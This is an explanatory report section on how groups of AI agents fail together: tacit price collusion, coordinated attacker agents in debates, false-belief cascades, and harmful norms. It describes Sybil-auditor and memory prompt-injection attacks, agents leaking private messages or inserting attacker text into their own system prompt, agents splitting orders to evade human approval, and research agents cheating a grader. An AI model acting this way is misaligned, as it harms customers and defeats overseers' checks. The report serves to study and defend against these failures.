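Prices can also be too high because the agents are bad at setting them. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it had performed best in a test with no competitor, and agents with the profit warning correctly answered that a lower price sells more. So incompetence is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it may explain part of it, since some prices were above even the monopoly level, which reduces the sellers' own profits.

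To find out why the agents kept prices high, the researchers reset finished runs to an early round, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. The agent set a substantially higher price. This is good evidence that concern about retaliation raises prices. The evidence that agents retaliated is weaker, because they tended to lower their prices after a rival did, but ordinary competitors do that too.

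A replication, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), used the same instructions with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found less collusion. With the profit warning, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the other instructions, 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. The effect of the wording therefore replicated, but the finding that both versions produce high prices did not.

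Sellers can also collude without setting prices directly. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market among themselves, so that they competed less.

### More sellers and different sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested whether this kind of collusion survives in more realistic markets. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and their instructions included a discount factor of 0.95. Each arrangement had ten runs. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

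The table shows the results as the number of sellers grew. The competitive and monopoly prices for three or more sellers follow from the demand formula that Keppo and colleagues used. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Index | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 0.73 | 195 |
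| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 1.00 | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 0.42 | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 0.26 | Not within 1,000 |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion breaks up as sellers are added, with prices only 3% above the competitive level when there are five. But they compare every group with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Against the correct benchmark for five sellers, prices were still about 15% too high, even when measured by the average lowest price in the final round. Three sellers colluded more successfully than two and reached the full monopoly price. Adding sellers weakened collusion only from the fourth onward and did not end it.

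Impatience can't explain the decline, at least by the simple condition above, because a discount factor of 0.95 is higher than five sellers need to sustain collusion. The agents seem to have had trouble coordinating. In their written reasoning, they wrote confidently about matching the others' price when there were three sellers, but repeatedly raised concerns about being undercut when there were five.

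Most differences between two sellers lowered their prices, but a difference in model size had little effect. Two identical, patient agents set prices 22% above the competitive level. When one agent optimized only for the current round, the excess fell to 10%. When only one could see its rival's past prices, it fell to 7%. A language model paired with a Q-learning program never settled on a stable price, and the excess was 2% or 8%, depending on whether the program kept learning. But when the 32-billion-parameter model was paired with a 14-billion-parameter one, the excess was still 21%. The larger model held a steady price, and the smaller one came to follow it.

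A shorter test with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per arrangement, gave less encouraging results. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. This markup fell only to 36% when the agents were unequally patient and to 42% when they had unequal data.

Buying models from different companies may not reduce collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) mixed models from several vendors in markets with more than two sellers and found that variety alone did not reduce it. The more strongly a model tended to raise prices, the less it gained from the high prices. Agents running on DeepSeek gained most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Together, these experiments suggest that differences in what sellers want or can see disrupt collusion more reliably than differences in who made their model.

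All of these markets are simulations. Keppo and colleagues cite a field study by Assad and colleagues (2024) in which pricing software raised profit margins only where every local competitor had adopted it. That is consistent with the programs having to respond to one another, but the study covered older software.

### Is tacit collusion an attack?

Tacit collusion counts as a population-level event because a pricing agent tested without competitors has nobody to collude with. It is an attack only when somebody causes it on purpose. If each firm has only asked its agent for more profit, there is no attacker, and the outcome is better described as a market failure. Customers still lose as much as they would to a deliberate cartel, and competition authorities have good reason to act.

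A shared vendor is well placed to coordinate prices among competitors. Suppose one company supplies pricing agents to five rival shops, takes a percentage of their revenue, and writes the default instructions for all five agents. Experiments by Fish and colleagues show that an innocent-looking sentence in an agent's instructions can raise prices. A shop that tested its own agent would see only a program trying to make a profit, as the shop wanted, and the shops would have made no agreement with each other. If the vendor chose the sentence because it raises prices, then the vendor coordinated the prices, and the shops' customers are the victims. The sentence would do the same harm even if the vendor didn't know its effect.

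An investigator would find no agreement between the shops. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how pricing algorithms blur the line between parallel conduct and agreement, and how opaque vendors make deterrence harder. Firms may still be held responsible for what their software does. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

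The vendor could also leave the instructions unchanged and pool its clients' price data, which would make every undercut visible. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, was about this kind of information sharing. Keppo and colleagues' data experiment supports only part of the theory behind that case, although they regard it as support for the theory. The support is partial because they compared two informed sellers with one informed and one uninformed seller, and did not test two uninformed sellers, which is closer to what a ban on sharing would produce.

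An outsider with no connection to the vendor might instead use prompt injection to put a sentence in an agent's memory. The experiment with replaced notes shows that a single sentence there can change the agent's price. A competing shop would have a motive, since it could charge slightly less than the inflated price and win customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* finds that a single participant can determine the price level or its stability in a mixed market. Each step is plausible, but Fish and colleagues edited the notes themselves, whereas an attacker would have to get past any protections on the agent's memory and sustain the effect long enough to matter.

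A less familiar form of collusion involves parties that do not compete with each other. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. This fits the definition only if customers expect the platform's recommendations to be independent of the sellers' interests, and they have less reason to expect that when the platform openly sells the top position.

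### Agents instructed to collude

Other researchers instruct agents to collude rather than testing whether they would. This shows how much damage a colluding group can do and how well defences work, but not how often such groups would form.

Ren and colleagues simulated a social network with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones, most of them running on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The malicious agents spread false news in one set of runs, and in another they promoted fraudulent sellers in an online shop with tactics such as fake reviews and fake refunds. The researchers measured success by ordinary agents' responses, such as the likes they gave or the purchases they made.

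Groups without a leader did more harm than groups in which one agent assigned the tasks. Ren and colleagues argue that this happened because agents that followed a leader came to behave alike and explored less. For the same total activity, more misinformation spread when many malicious agents each acted rarely than when one acted often. A single malicious agent even reduced the spread of misinformation, and clear harm appeared only with more than ten.

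The groups adapted to countermeasures. Halfway through, the platform began putting a warning on every malicious post, which no real platform can do. Misinformation then spread more slowly, but the malicious agents wrote many more new posts and chose their words more carefully. When a GPT-4 detector looked for malicious agents to ban, those it had not banned began to imitate ordinary users, and it found a smaller share of them over time. Its accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.3%. Even the higher figure is not much better than the 90% a detector would get by never accusing anyone, since 90% of the population was innocent.

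*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 300 attacks, of six types, on teams of four agents that share tasks in news, education, finance, healthcare and law. Fifty of the attacks involve collusion, in which altered instructions tell agents to work together towards the attacker's goal. The researchers tested ten models in three kinds of team: one with a central orchestrator, one in which agents take turns, and one in which they hand tasks to each other. They found the teams highly vulnerable across the six types of attack. Their definition of a colluding attack allows "one or more" adversarial agents, so it includes attacks by a single agent, which are not collusion in the usual sense.

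To isolate the effect of coordination, *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng et al., 2026) compares attackers that coordinate with attackers that don't. It uses teams of five agents, two of them malicious, that discuss a problem for up to three rounds. In "false consensus", the attackers endorse each other's wrong answer and question anyone who disagrees. In "targeted suppression", they keep casting doubt on one honest agent, whether or not it is right. In "group exclusion", they paralyse the discussion by rejecting everything that agents outside their group contribute. In one example, the attackers want to remove a necessary safety check from some code. An honest agent refutes them when they argue separately but is misled when they support each other.

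The table gives the share of problems on which the team's final answer was wrong, averaged over five sets of mathematics, knowledge and coding questions.

| Model | Best uncoordinated attack | False consensus | Targeted suppression | Group exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.6% | 46.4% | 42.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8% | 52.0% | 50.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4% | 53.6% | 47.8% | 54.4% |

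Coordination always helped the attackers, by anywhere from less than half a percentage point to 19 points. The gain was smallest on the largest Qwen model, which one of the uncoordinated attacks already misled almost half the time. Two colluders are a large minority in a team of five, and the results don't show what two could do in a team of fifty.

GroupGuard, the defence that Tao and colleagues propose, has three stages. An auditing agent first labels each message as support, questioning or information and builds a network of who supports and questions whom. For false consensus, it gives each close-knit group a suspicion score:

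suspicion = α × loyalty + (1 − α) × aggression

Loyalty measures how strongly members support one another, aggression measures how strongly they question those who disagree, and α sets the balance between the two. Two honest agents that notice the same mistake would also score highly, so the system doesn't act on the score alone. It gives the suspects trick questions that malicious agents tend to answer differently from honest ones. Agents that fail can no longer send messages to the team.

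The highest detection accuracy that Tao and colleagues report is 88%. They chose the trick questions by trying them on simulated agents whose loyalties they knew. The questions are likely to expose a colluder that behaves like those agents, but one that recognises the test could answer honestly and then resume colluding.

### Remedies from antitrust

Competition authorities have long fought cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines which of the authorities' methods might work on agents.

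One is leniency, which offers immunity to the first member of a cartel that reports it. In the EU's case against a cartel of truck makers, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel, while the European Commission fined the group €2.93 billion. Leniency could also work for agents. In the pricing game, suppose auditors catch the two sellers on one day in a hundred and fine each $1,000. Collusion then costs each seller $10 a day in expected fines, which leaves $40 of the $50 daily profit. If a seller that undercuts the other can also report it and escape the fine, the discount factor δ needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.6. But if an agent's discount factor is close to 1, the expected fine would have to cancel nearly the whole $50 to deter it from colluding.

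Idowu and colleagues expect leniency for agents to be especially effective against tacit collusion, because no agent could be sure that another wouldn't report it. This seems doubtful. A member of an explicit cartel has messages or records that investigators lack, but an agent that has only matched a competitor's price has nothing to reveal, since the prices are already public. Rewards for reporting could also lead agents to accuse honest rivals. And the threat works only if each party fears that the other will confess first, whereas copies of one model may reason so similarly that they all confess or none does.

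Audits don't depend on a confession. Regulators of electricity markets and public procurement already search bids for suspicious patterns, and statistical methods can pick out collusive tenders. For agents, Garra tested two interventions that resemble an audit, using the same index as the table of sellers above. Agents with the profit warning in their instructions and no regulator scored 0.57. Telling them that somebody was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24. Deducting expected damages, which grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, from their profits reduced it to 0.08, even though nobody had told the agents about the deductions. Garra tested only one model, with seven runs per condition, so the ranking is tentative.

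The damages worked partly because Garra's regulator calculated the overcharge from the exact competitive and monopoly prices. A real authority would have to estimate these prices, and firms would dispute the estimates. Auditing agents is also difficult because, as Idowu and colleagues note, it is hard to attribute a collusive outcome to a particular agent, and a developer can relaunch a banned agent with slight changes under a new name. The adaptation that Ren and colleagues observed also suggests that detectors need regular retesting against agents that know about them.

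Firms could instruct their agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this with two patient GPT-5-mini agents, prices fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. But a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add the instruction, and outsiders may be unable to check whether it did. Bringing in new competitors avoids this problem. In Garra's experiment, a third seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level pushed the language models' prices below the competitive benchmark. But part of that effect is ordinary competition, and an authority can't easily create a real competitor for every market.

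Shuffled membership attacks the relationship that collusion depends on. If the same two agents meet again in the next round with probability r, and a new partner knows nothing about the past, an undercutter can escape its punishment when the pair breaks up. The condition for collusion becomes

δr ≥ 1/2

With a discount factor of 0.95, collusion is unstable if the agents have less than about a 53% chance of meeting again. This theoretical result assumes that newcomers are ignorant. A public record of past behaviour would let new partners punish an agent for undercutting a previous one, and a new partner that runs on the same model might be ready to collude from the start.

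Human institutions use rotation more narrowly than the theory does. Agencies rotate their staff so that overseers don't grow too close to the firms they regulate, but nobody can rotate the firms, and a shop can't regularly change its competitors. Rotation suits a company that assigns verifiers to executors because it controls who works with whom, although the company loses whatever the old pairs had learned about working together.

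## The spread of false beliefs

An agent often can't check a claim itself, so it relies partly on what other agents have concluded. This goes wrong when their agreement rests on less evidence than it seems to. In an information cascade, later agents follow earlier ones and stop adding evidence. In double counting, an agent hears one report several times and counts each repetition as new evidence. An attacker can cause either problem.

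### Information cascades

Suppose purchasing agents at many companies are deciding whether a supplier is about to go bankrupt. At first, bankruptcy and survival are equally likely. Each agent has some private evidence, such as late deliveries to its own company, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The agents post their conclusions on a shared forum one after another, without giving reasons.

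The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch analysed sequences like this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). The first agent follows its own evidence because it has nothing else to go on. The second agent has its own evidence and the first agent's conclusion. If the two conflict, they balance exactly, and we can assume the agent trusts its own evidence. The chance that both agents are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

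Now suppose that the supplier is sound but the first two agents have both announced a bankruptcy. The third agent's evidence correctly suggests that the supplier will survive. For this agent, the odds of bankruptcy (its probability divided by the probability of survival) are

(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 7 ÷ 3

which is a probability of 70%. The third agent should therefore announce a bankruptcy too. It would have done so whatever its own evidence suggested, so the fourth agent learns nothing from the announcement and faces the same choice. The same is true of every later agent. A thousand of them may agree, but their agreement still rests on two pieces of evidence.

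If the first two agents disagree, their conclusions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. Each pair starts a correct cascade 49% of the time, a wrong one 9% of the time and none 42% of the time. The chance that the agents eventually settle into a wrong cascade is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. In the original model, an agent with balanced evidence tosses a coin, which raises this to about 25%. If 101 agents instead voted based only on their own evidence, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

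In theory, an attacker who posts the first two conclusions can start a wrong cascade every time, without doing anything further. But this works only if the other agents trust the posts. If the third agent thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that one attacker wrote both posts regardless of the truth, it should follow its own evidence. Better evidence can also break a cascade. An agent whose evidence is right 85% of the time should follow it over the two posts, and if the other agents know how good that evidence is, they should reconsider too.

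### Counting one report several times

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an agent then hears it from a source that is right 80% of the time. The odds that the claim is true are now 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 to 1. If three such sources report it independently, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. But if two of them are only repeating the third, the odds are still 4 to 1.

| Three matching reports | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
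|---|---|---|
| All independent | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Each later report has a 50% chance of being a copy | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One report and two copies | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| All from someone who would make the claim whether or not it was true | 1 to 1 | 50% |

An agent that mistakes copies for independent reports will be 98.5% confident when it should be 80%, so it will be wrong about 13 times as often as it expects.

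Double counting also makes a cascade harder to stop. After ten agents have announced the supplier's bankruptcy, an agent that understands cascades knows that only the first two announcements carry information, and puts the odds of bankruptcy at about 5 to 1. An agent that treats all ten as independent puts them at about 4,800 to 1, so evidence that should have ended the cascade is far too weak to change this second agent's mind.

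The copies can also come from the agent itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how an agent can store an early error as an assumption and later read it back as if it were corroboration. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies a public version of this loop. An honest agent accepts a fabricated claim and publishes an article supporting it, and the article then appears in another agent's search results. The article's author is sincere and has no connection to the attacker, but the article gives the second agent no more evidence than the first agent had.

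### Witnesses who vouch for one another

The three false auditors in Microsoft Research's test, described earlier, exploited double counting. One attacker controlled all three, so a victim that asked one auditor to confirm another's request was asking the attacker again. The attacker needed only the platform's standard sign-up to register these Sybil identities, and each used different wording so that the three would look unrelated.

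Microsoft Research describes three agents that complied. One heard from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with a list of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another worked through a checklist and disclosed its past dealings. A third ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, the standing instructions that govern everything an agent does. This is probably the most serious result, because the attacker could then influence the agent's later work without contacting it again. One agent also claimed to have completed the verification, but the system logs contained no record of it.

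Some agents refused. One wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the request "social engineering by consensus". Both had recognized that three strangers do not become trustworthy by vouching for one another. Microsoft Research does not report how many agents refused or what set them apart. The agents on the platform had different models, instructions and histories, any of which could explain why only some refused.

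An agent can also reject a false claim for a bad reason. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an account of a live exercise in attacking agents, describes two agents that had to judge a claim that someone had taken over a Discord account they trusted. They correctly rejected the claim, but they had checked it by asking the account itself, and an attacker in control of the account would have given the same reassurance. Each agent then took the other's agreement as support, although both had relied on the same account. A tester who recorded only the outcome would count this as a successful defence, even though the same reasoning would have failed if the claim had been true.

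In both cases the agents needed a channel that the suspect party didn't control. A victim of the false auditors could have asked its own principal whether there was an audit.

### False news in simulated towns

Emergence AI tested a larger group in Emergence World 2, an experiment that began on 29 June 2026 and ran for 16 days. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the company built eight simulated towns with ten agents each. All the towns started in the same state, with a town hall, a bank, a library and more than 120 tools, and the agents could read real daily news. In seven towns, all ten agents ran on the same model, with a different model in each town. The eighth town used a mixture of models.

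On the tenth day, the researchers sent a false notice in the name of the town hall, claiming that human legislators were organising to shut down leading AI projects, including the town and its inhabitants. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that the town running on Grok 4.3 had died out on the fourth day, so at most seven towns can have received the notice. In every town that received it, some agents acted on the claim or published it before checking, according to the French site Techno-Science. Those agents could then pass it on as true.

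The agents in the Gemini town reacted most strongly. Within minutes they invented a parallel world that they could supposedly copy themselves to, and agreed to move there together at eight in the evening. They passed a constitutional amendment 78 minutes after the notice and five more later, and voted unanimously to dissolve the town's bank. They spent days organising against the threat, and Qubit reports that none of them checked whether it was real.

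The agents in the DeepSeek town checked and established within 2 hours and 45 minutes that no such law existed, and one of them published the finding. Over the next five days, the town's agents still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 from the agent that had published the finding.

A likely explanation is that the claim was by then in many messages and notes, while the refutation was in few. An agent that retrieved ten old messages about the shutdown and none about the correction would have good reason to believe in the shutdown again. Cascade theory is a less likely explanation, because rational agents in a cascade should change their minds when somebody publishes better evidence, and certainly when they have found it themselves. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) compares such failures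 in agents with lasting memory to two known weaknesses of human memory. People confuse what somebody told them with what they observed, and they can still be influenced by a claim from an unreliable source after forgetting where it came from.

Planted content also survived an earlier attack in the experiment. On the fourth day, the researchers began sending messages that promised free credit and led to code for the agents to run. About 46 hours after the attack ended, an agent in the Gemini town found the attacker's link in an old message and tried to open it again, but the page was offline. In the Mistral town, three agents had saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. None of the towns removed the traces of the attack. The researchers would have missed all of this if they had ended the test with the last malicious message.

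It is less clear how much of the false belief spread from agent to agent. The notice arrived through the agents' own inboxes and the town noticeboard, so ten agents could have believed it without copying one another. A control would have sent the same notice to one agent alone in a town. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents did accept false information from one another without verifying it, but gives no rate. The invented parallel world is better evidence of spread because the notice didn't mention one. Each model also had only one town, so the contrast between DeepSeek and Gemini may be partly due to chance.

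### Conformity and the shape of the network

An agent may go along with a majority even when it has good evidence that the majority is wrong. In Solomon Asch's psychology experiments in the 1950s, people gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines after everyone else in the group had done so. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* reports that signs of consensus were also especially effective at influencing the agents in its experiments.

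In the experiment by Tao and colleagues described earlier, attackers that backed each other's wrong answer misled teams more often than attackers that didn't coordinate. But the coordinated attackers also pressured dissenters, so their agreement may explain only part of the difference.

These results don't show why the agents gave way to their peers. They may have treated agreement as evidence, or their training may have made them reluctant to contradict others. An experimenter could test these explanations by telling an agent that all its peers had read the same article. An agent that was weighing evidence should then give their agreement much less weight, while one that was reluctant to disagree would still follow them. As a defence, better information about sources would help only the agent that weighs evidence.

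The spread of a false belief also depends on who listens to whom. In a simple model that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with the average of its own opinion and those of the agents it hears. Suppose that one of ten agents is an attacker that never changes its opinion, and the other nine start with the opposite view. If everyone hears everyone else, the nine move halfway to the attacker's view in about seven rounds. If the agents form a star, in which the outer agents hear only the one in the centre, an attacker in the centre needs one round to move the others halfway, while an attacker at the edge needs about 19.

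In all three cases the nine agents eventually adopt the attacker's view completely, because they never stop listening. The figures are only an illustration, since language models don't average numbers this way. But Li and colleagues similarly argue that repeated exposure can entrench a wrong belief in a group of agents even when each message has little effect. The star resembles a team with an orchestrator, which suggests that the orchestrator deserves the most protection. It is also the agent best placed to notice that several reports share a source, since it sees all of them.

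### When the first mistake is honest

A false belief can spread without an attacker, as the misread sales figure described earlier did. If the first two purchasing agents misread the supplier's accounts, they start the same cascade as a competitor who plants two posts, but only the competitor has made an attack.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies how falsehoods spread without deliberate deception. The researchers give some agents a false passage as extra information, without telling them to mislead anyone, and let them debate a question with agents that haven't seen it, in groups of three or five. Models also answer with and without the passage outside a debate, so the passage's effect on a single agent can be separated from the debate's effect on the group. Earlier research cited in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent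 Social Networks* indicates that misinformed agents may keep and relay a falsehood even when no participant is hostile, and that the outcome depends on who is in the group and how it reaches decisions.

An investigator therefore can't infer an attack from one wrong cascade, since honest agents produce one about 16% of the time in the example above. A series of errors that all benefit the same party would be more suspicious. Tracing the claim to its source also helps, because an honest agent can usually produce the reports it misread. An honest agent also has no reason to resist a correction, while an attacker can respond with more false evidence.

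### Defences and what they cost

The most direct protection against cascades is to have agents record their own judgement before they see anyone else's. Suppose 11 agents vote on the supplier and two of the votes are planted. The nine honest agents still produce a correct majority 73% of the time, compared with 92% if all 11 agents were honest. If the agents had posted in sequence after the two planted posts, all nine would have been misled every time. However, voting independently requires every agent to examine the evidence itself, so the group loses the main benefit of relying on others, which is less work. The votes of agents that share a model or a source are also less independent than this calculation assumes. An attacker with enough Sybil identities can still outvote the honest agents.

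Tracing claims to their source would help agents to recognise copies. Each message would carry a record of where its claim came from, and agents would keep that record when they summarised or forwarded the message. Microsoft Research recommends logs of this kind, along with tools that trace messages across agents. The logs require storage and shared standards, and they may reveal private sources. If an honest agent publishes an article based on a fabricated claim and leaves out where it got the claim, the trail ends at that agent. Even a complete trail shows only where a claim originated, not whether it is true, because an attacker can publish a false document under a real name for others to trace the claim to.

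With such records, an agent could count sources instead of messages, so ten messages that go back to one article would count once. This is the right way to treat the false auditors, but the agent may not be able to tell that they are one party, because their messages were written to look unrelated. The rule can also discard real evidence. If three inspectors read the same article and then each visit the factory, an agent that merged their reports would be 80% confident when it should be 98.5% confident. If it needed 95% confidence to act, it would wrongly do nothing. A determined attacker can respond to the rule by creating three websites with different owners and wording. That takes more work than repeating one message, but perhaps not much more now that language models can write the text.

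An agent is safer checking a claim with a source it chooses than counting the sources that send it the claim. It might ask its principal, or look up an organisation's contact details in a directory it already trusts. Attackers would then have to compromise that source. But each check takes time, and a principal who receives dozens of requests a day may begin to approve them without reading them.

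Li and colleagues propose a more ambitious system of auditable belief updates. They use "beliefs" to mean the commitments that an agent stores and acts on, without claiming that a model really believes anything. The system keeps these beliefs in an explicit graph outside the model. When a message arrives, the software proposes a change to the graph and records the evidence for it. A component called the Cognitive Firewall limits or rejects the change if the evidence is weak and the message relies on cues that exploit the agent's vulnerabilities. In the supplier example, ten urgent posts with no supporting documents should have little effect on the graph.

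This kind of record could also make corrections work better. If the agents in the DeepSeek town had linked every belief about the shutdown to the false notice, software could have withdrawn them all once an agent refuted the notice. But someone must first turn ordinary text into entries in the graph, and a mistaken entry would look like a well-documented belief. Li and colleagues acknowledge this grounding problem, as well as false positives, the difficulty of running the system at scale and the risk of misuse. The firewall looks for weak evidence combined with manipulative cues, so an attacker could also adapt by writing calmly and attaching forged documents.

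Other defences slow the spread of a claim so that agents have time to check it. Microsoft Research suggests limiting how often agents can forward a message and how many times it can be passed on. A three-hour delay on the town hall's notice would have given the DeepSeek agents time to refute it before it spread. The same delay would also have held up a real warning, and it would not have helped the Gemini agents, who never checked.

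Correct beliefs may not be enough to protect agents. During the earlier attack in Emergence's experiment, an agent in the Gemini town identified the threat within minutes and the agents warned one another, but some still opened the link or ran the code. The company concludes that the surrounding software should prevent agents from running code from outside, paying unknown accounts or saving a stranger's text in their notes. Emergence has an interest in this conclusion because it sells services built on the approach, but the behaviour it observed supports the conclusion. Such restrictions limit what an agent can do with a false belief, but they can't stop it from giving its principal bad advice.

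## The spread of harmful norms

A norm is a group's shared expectation about what its members do or may do. A harmful norm can spread even if nobody believes anything false. Suppose a company requires its purchasing agents to get a human's approval for any order above $10,000. One agent avoids the wait by splitting a $15,000 order in two, and other agents see both halves go through. They know that splitting an order evades the rule, but they begin to do the same.

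An agent that wrongly thinks a supplier is bankrupt should change its mind once it sees the supplier's accounts, but the purchasing agents have no such mistake to correct. One of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident didn't either. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* reports that this agent acknowledged the exploit was outside the intended scope but went on because "task impossible, peers doing it".

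Norms and beliefs overlap, however, because peers' behaviour is also evidence. If ten colleagues open a locked folder, somebody may have lifted the restriction. Their behaviour may also be accurate evidence that nobody enforces the rule. And it can put an agent that follows the rule at a greater disadvantage, since the agent falls behind the others while it waits for approval. An experimenter who sees an agent copy its peers still has to find out which of these reasons led it to do so.

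### How one member can move a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains why two nearly identical groups can behave very differently. In its model, each member has a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that member joins in. A member with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone, and one with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others.

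In a group of 100 whose members have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first member acts unprompted. That prompts the member with a threshold of 1 to join, the two of them prompt the member with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 join. If the second member's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first member would act, because nobody would be willing to be second. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, and a tester who examined the members one at a time would find the two groups almost indistinguishable.

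An attacker can close the gap by planting one agent that breaks the rule regardless of what others do. The group then sees two rule-breakers instead of one. Both members with a threshold of 2 join, which makes four, and all 100 members soon follow.

It takes more planted agents to sway a more cautious group, but the result is still all or nothing. Suppose that nobody has a threshold below 10 and that two members have each threshold from 10 to 59. Nine planted agents would sway nobody, but ten would bring in the whole group. The attacker doesn't have to know in advance how many it needs, because it can keep adding Sybil identities until the group follows. The planted agents don't even have to break the rule, as long as they convince the others that they did.

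Unlike in an information cascade, each additional member adds real pressure, so an agent that understands the process perfectly may still join. The model simplifies reality by assuming that everyone sees the same total, that thresholds never change and that nobody stops after joining.

### Conventions and critical mass

Some norms matter only because people agree on them, such as which side of the road to drive on. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied such norms in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). Their agents met in pairs, and each chose a name from a list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could remember only its own recent encounters, but the groups still settled on shared names. According to the summary in *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026), committed minorities that reached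 a critical mass could then shift these conventions.

A simplified version of the game shows why there is a critical mass. Suppose each ordinary agent remembers the names its last five partners used and picks the more common one. Everybody uses the old name except a committed fraction p, who always use the new one. If x is the share of all agents using the new name, the population settles where

x = p + (1 − p)(10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵)

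The second bracket is the probability that at least three of the last five partners used the new name. With p at 10%, only about 1% of the ordinary agents use the new name at any time. Once p passes about 16.5%, the only solution is x = 1, and every ordinary agent switches to the new name.

The critical mass depends on details such as how many past partners agents remember. If they remember three instead of five, it falls to about 11%, because a short run of unusual encounters is enough to sway them. In a 2018 experiment with people, Damon Centola, Baronchelli and colleagues found that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. An attacker may therefore need far less than a majority, but neither figure predicts the share needed on a real platform.

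A convention can do harm even when no rule forbids it. For example, agents at several firms might pass approved invoices to one another in a format that names the human who approved them. An attacker's agents could use a shorter format without the name and reject invoices in the old format. Once enough agents used the short format, the honest ones would adopt it to avoid rejections, and nobody could see who approved each invoice. Agents in this example gain by matching their peers, as in a naming game. In the experiments with forbidden acts described below, agents often gain nothing from agreement itself, so results from naming games may not apply to those experiments.

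### A cheat that spread without an attacker

Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed rule-breaking spread among agents in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). They asked 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, some simple and some still unsolved, and an automatic grader checked the proofs. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, the instructions forbade attempts to get around the grader and warned that such submissions would earn no credit. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system added every proof the grader accepted.

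In the first hour or so, the agents solved 37 of the problems honestly. One agent then found a way to make the grader accept invalid proofs, and within 27 minutes agents had used it to pass the other 34. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the cheat spread when agents searching the library for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs, worked out the method and saved it in their own notes.

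Most of the 100 agents did not use the cheat. Sixty-two never noticed it, and 24 refused to use it and objected. Nine used it without hesitation, and five used it after first holding back. So 14 of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat used it.

The five converts are the clearest evidence of a spreading norm, because they changed their behaviour after watching their peers. The other nine may have needed only to learn the method. A tester could check this by isolating one of the nine and showing it the method, with the same grader in place. If the agent still cheats, its willingness to cheat does not depend on the population, even though it learned the method from a peer.

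One agent that turned to cheating reasoned that the warning "now appears to be a bluff", since others had submitted false proofs without any penalty. As far as it could see, that was correct. Others gave in because the system locked each problem to whoever submitted an accepted proof first, so an agent could work hard on a genuine proof and still lose the problem to one that cheated. Each accepted false proof therefore made cheating look safer and left fewer problems for honest agents. The locking rule also let cheating do great damage without becoming common, since fourteen agents were enough to take all the remaining problems.

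The cheating arose by accident in a badly protected system. The researchers had not set out to test for it, and nobody planted the method. However, an attacker who found the flaw first could have started the same process by placing one false proof in the library. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs but does not say how many, so we do not know how often agents like these would adopt it.

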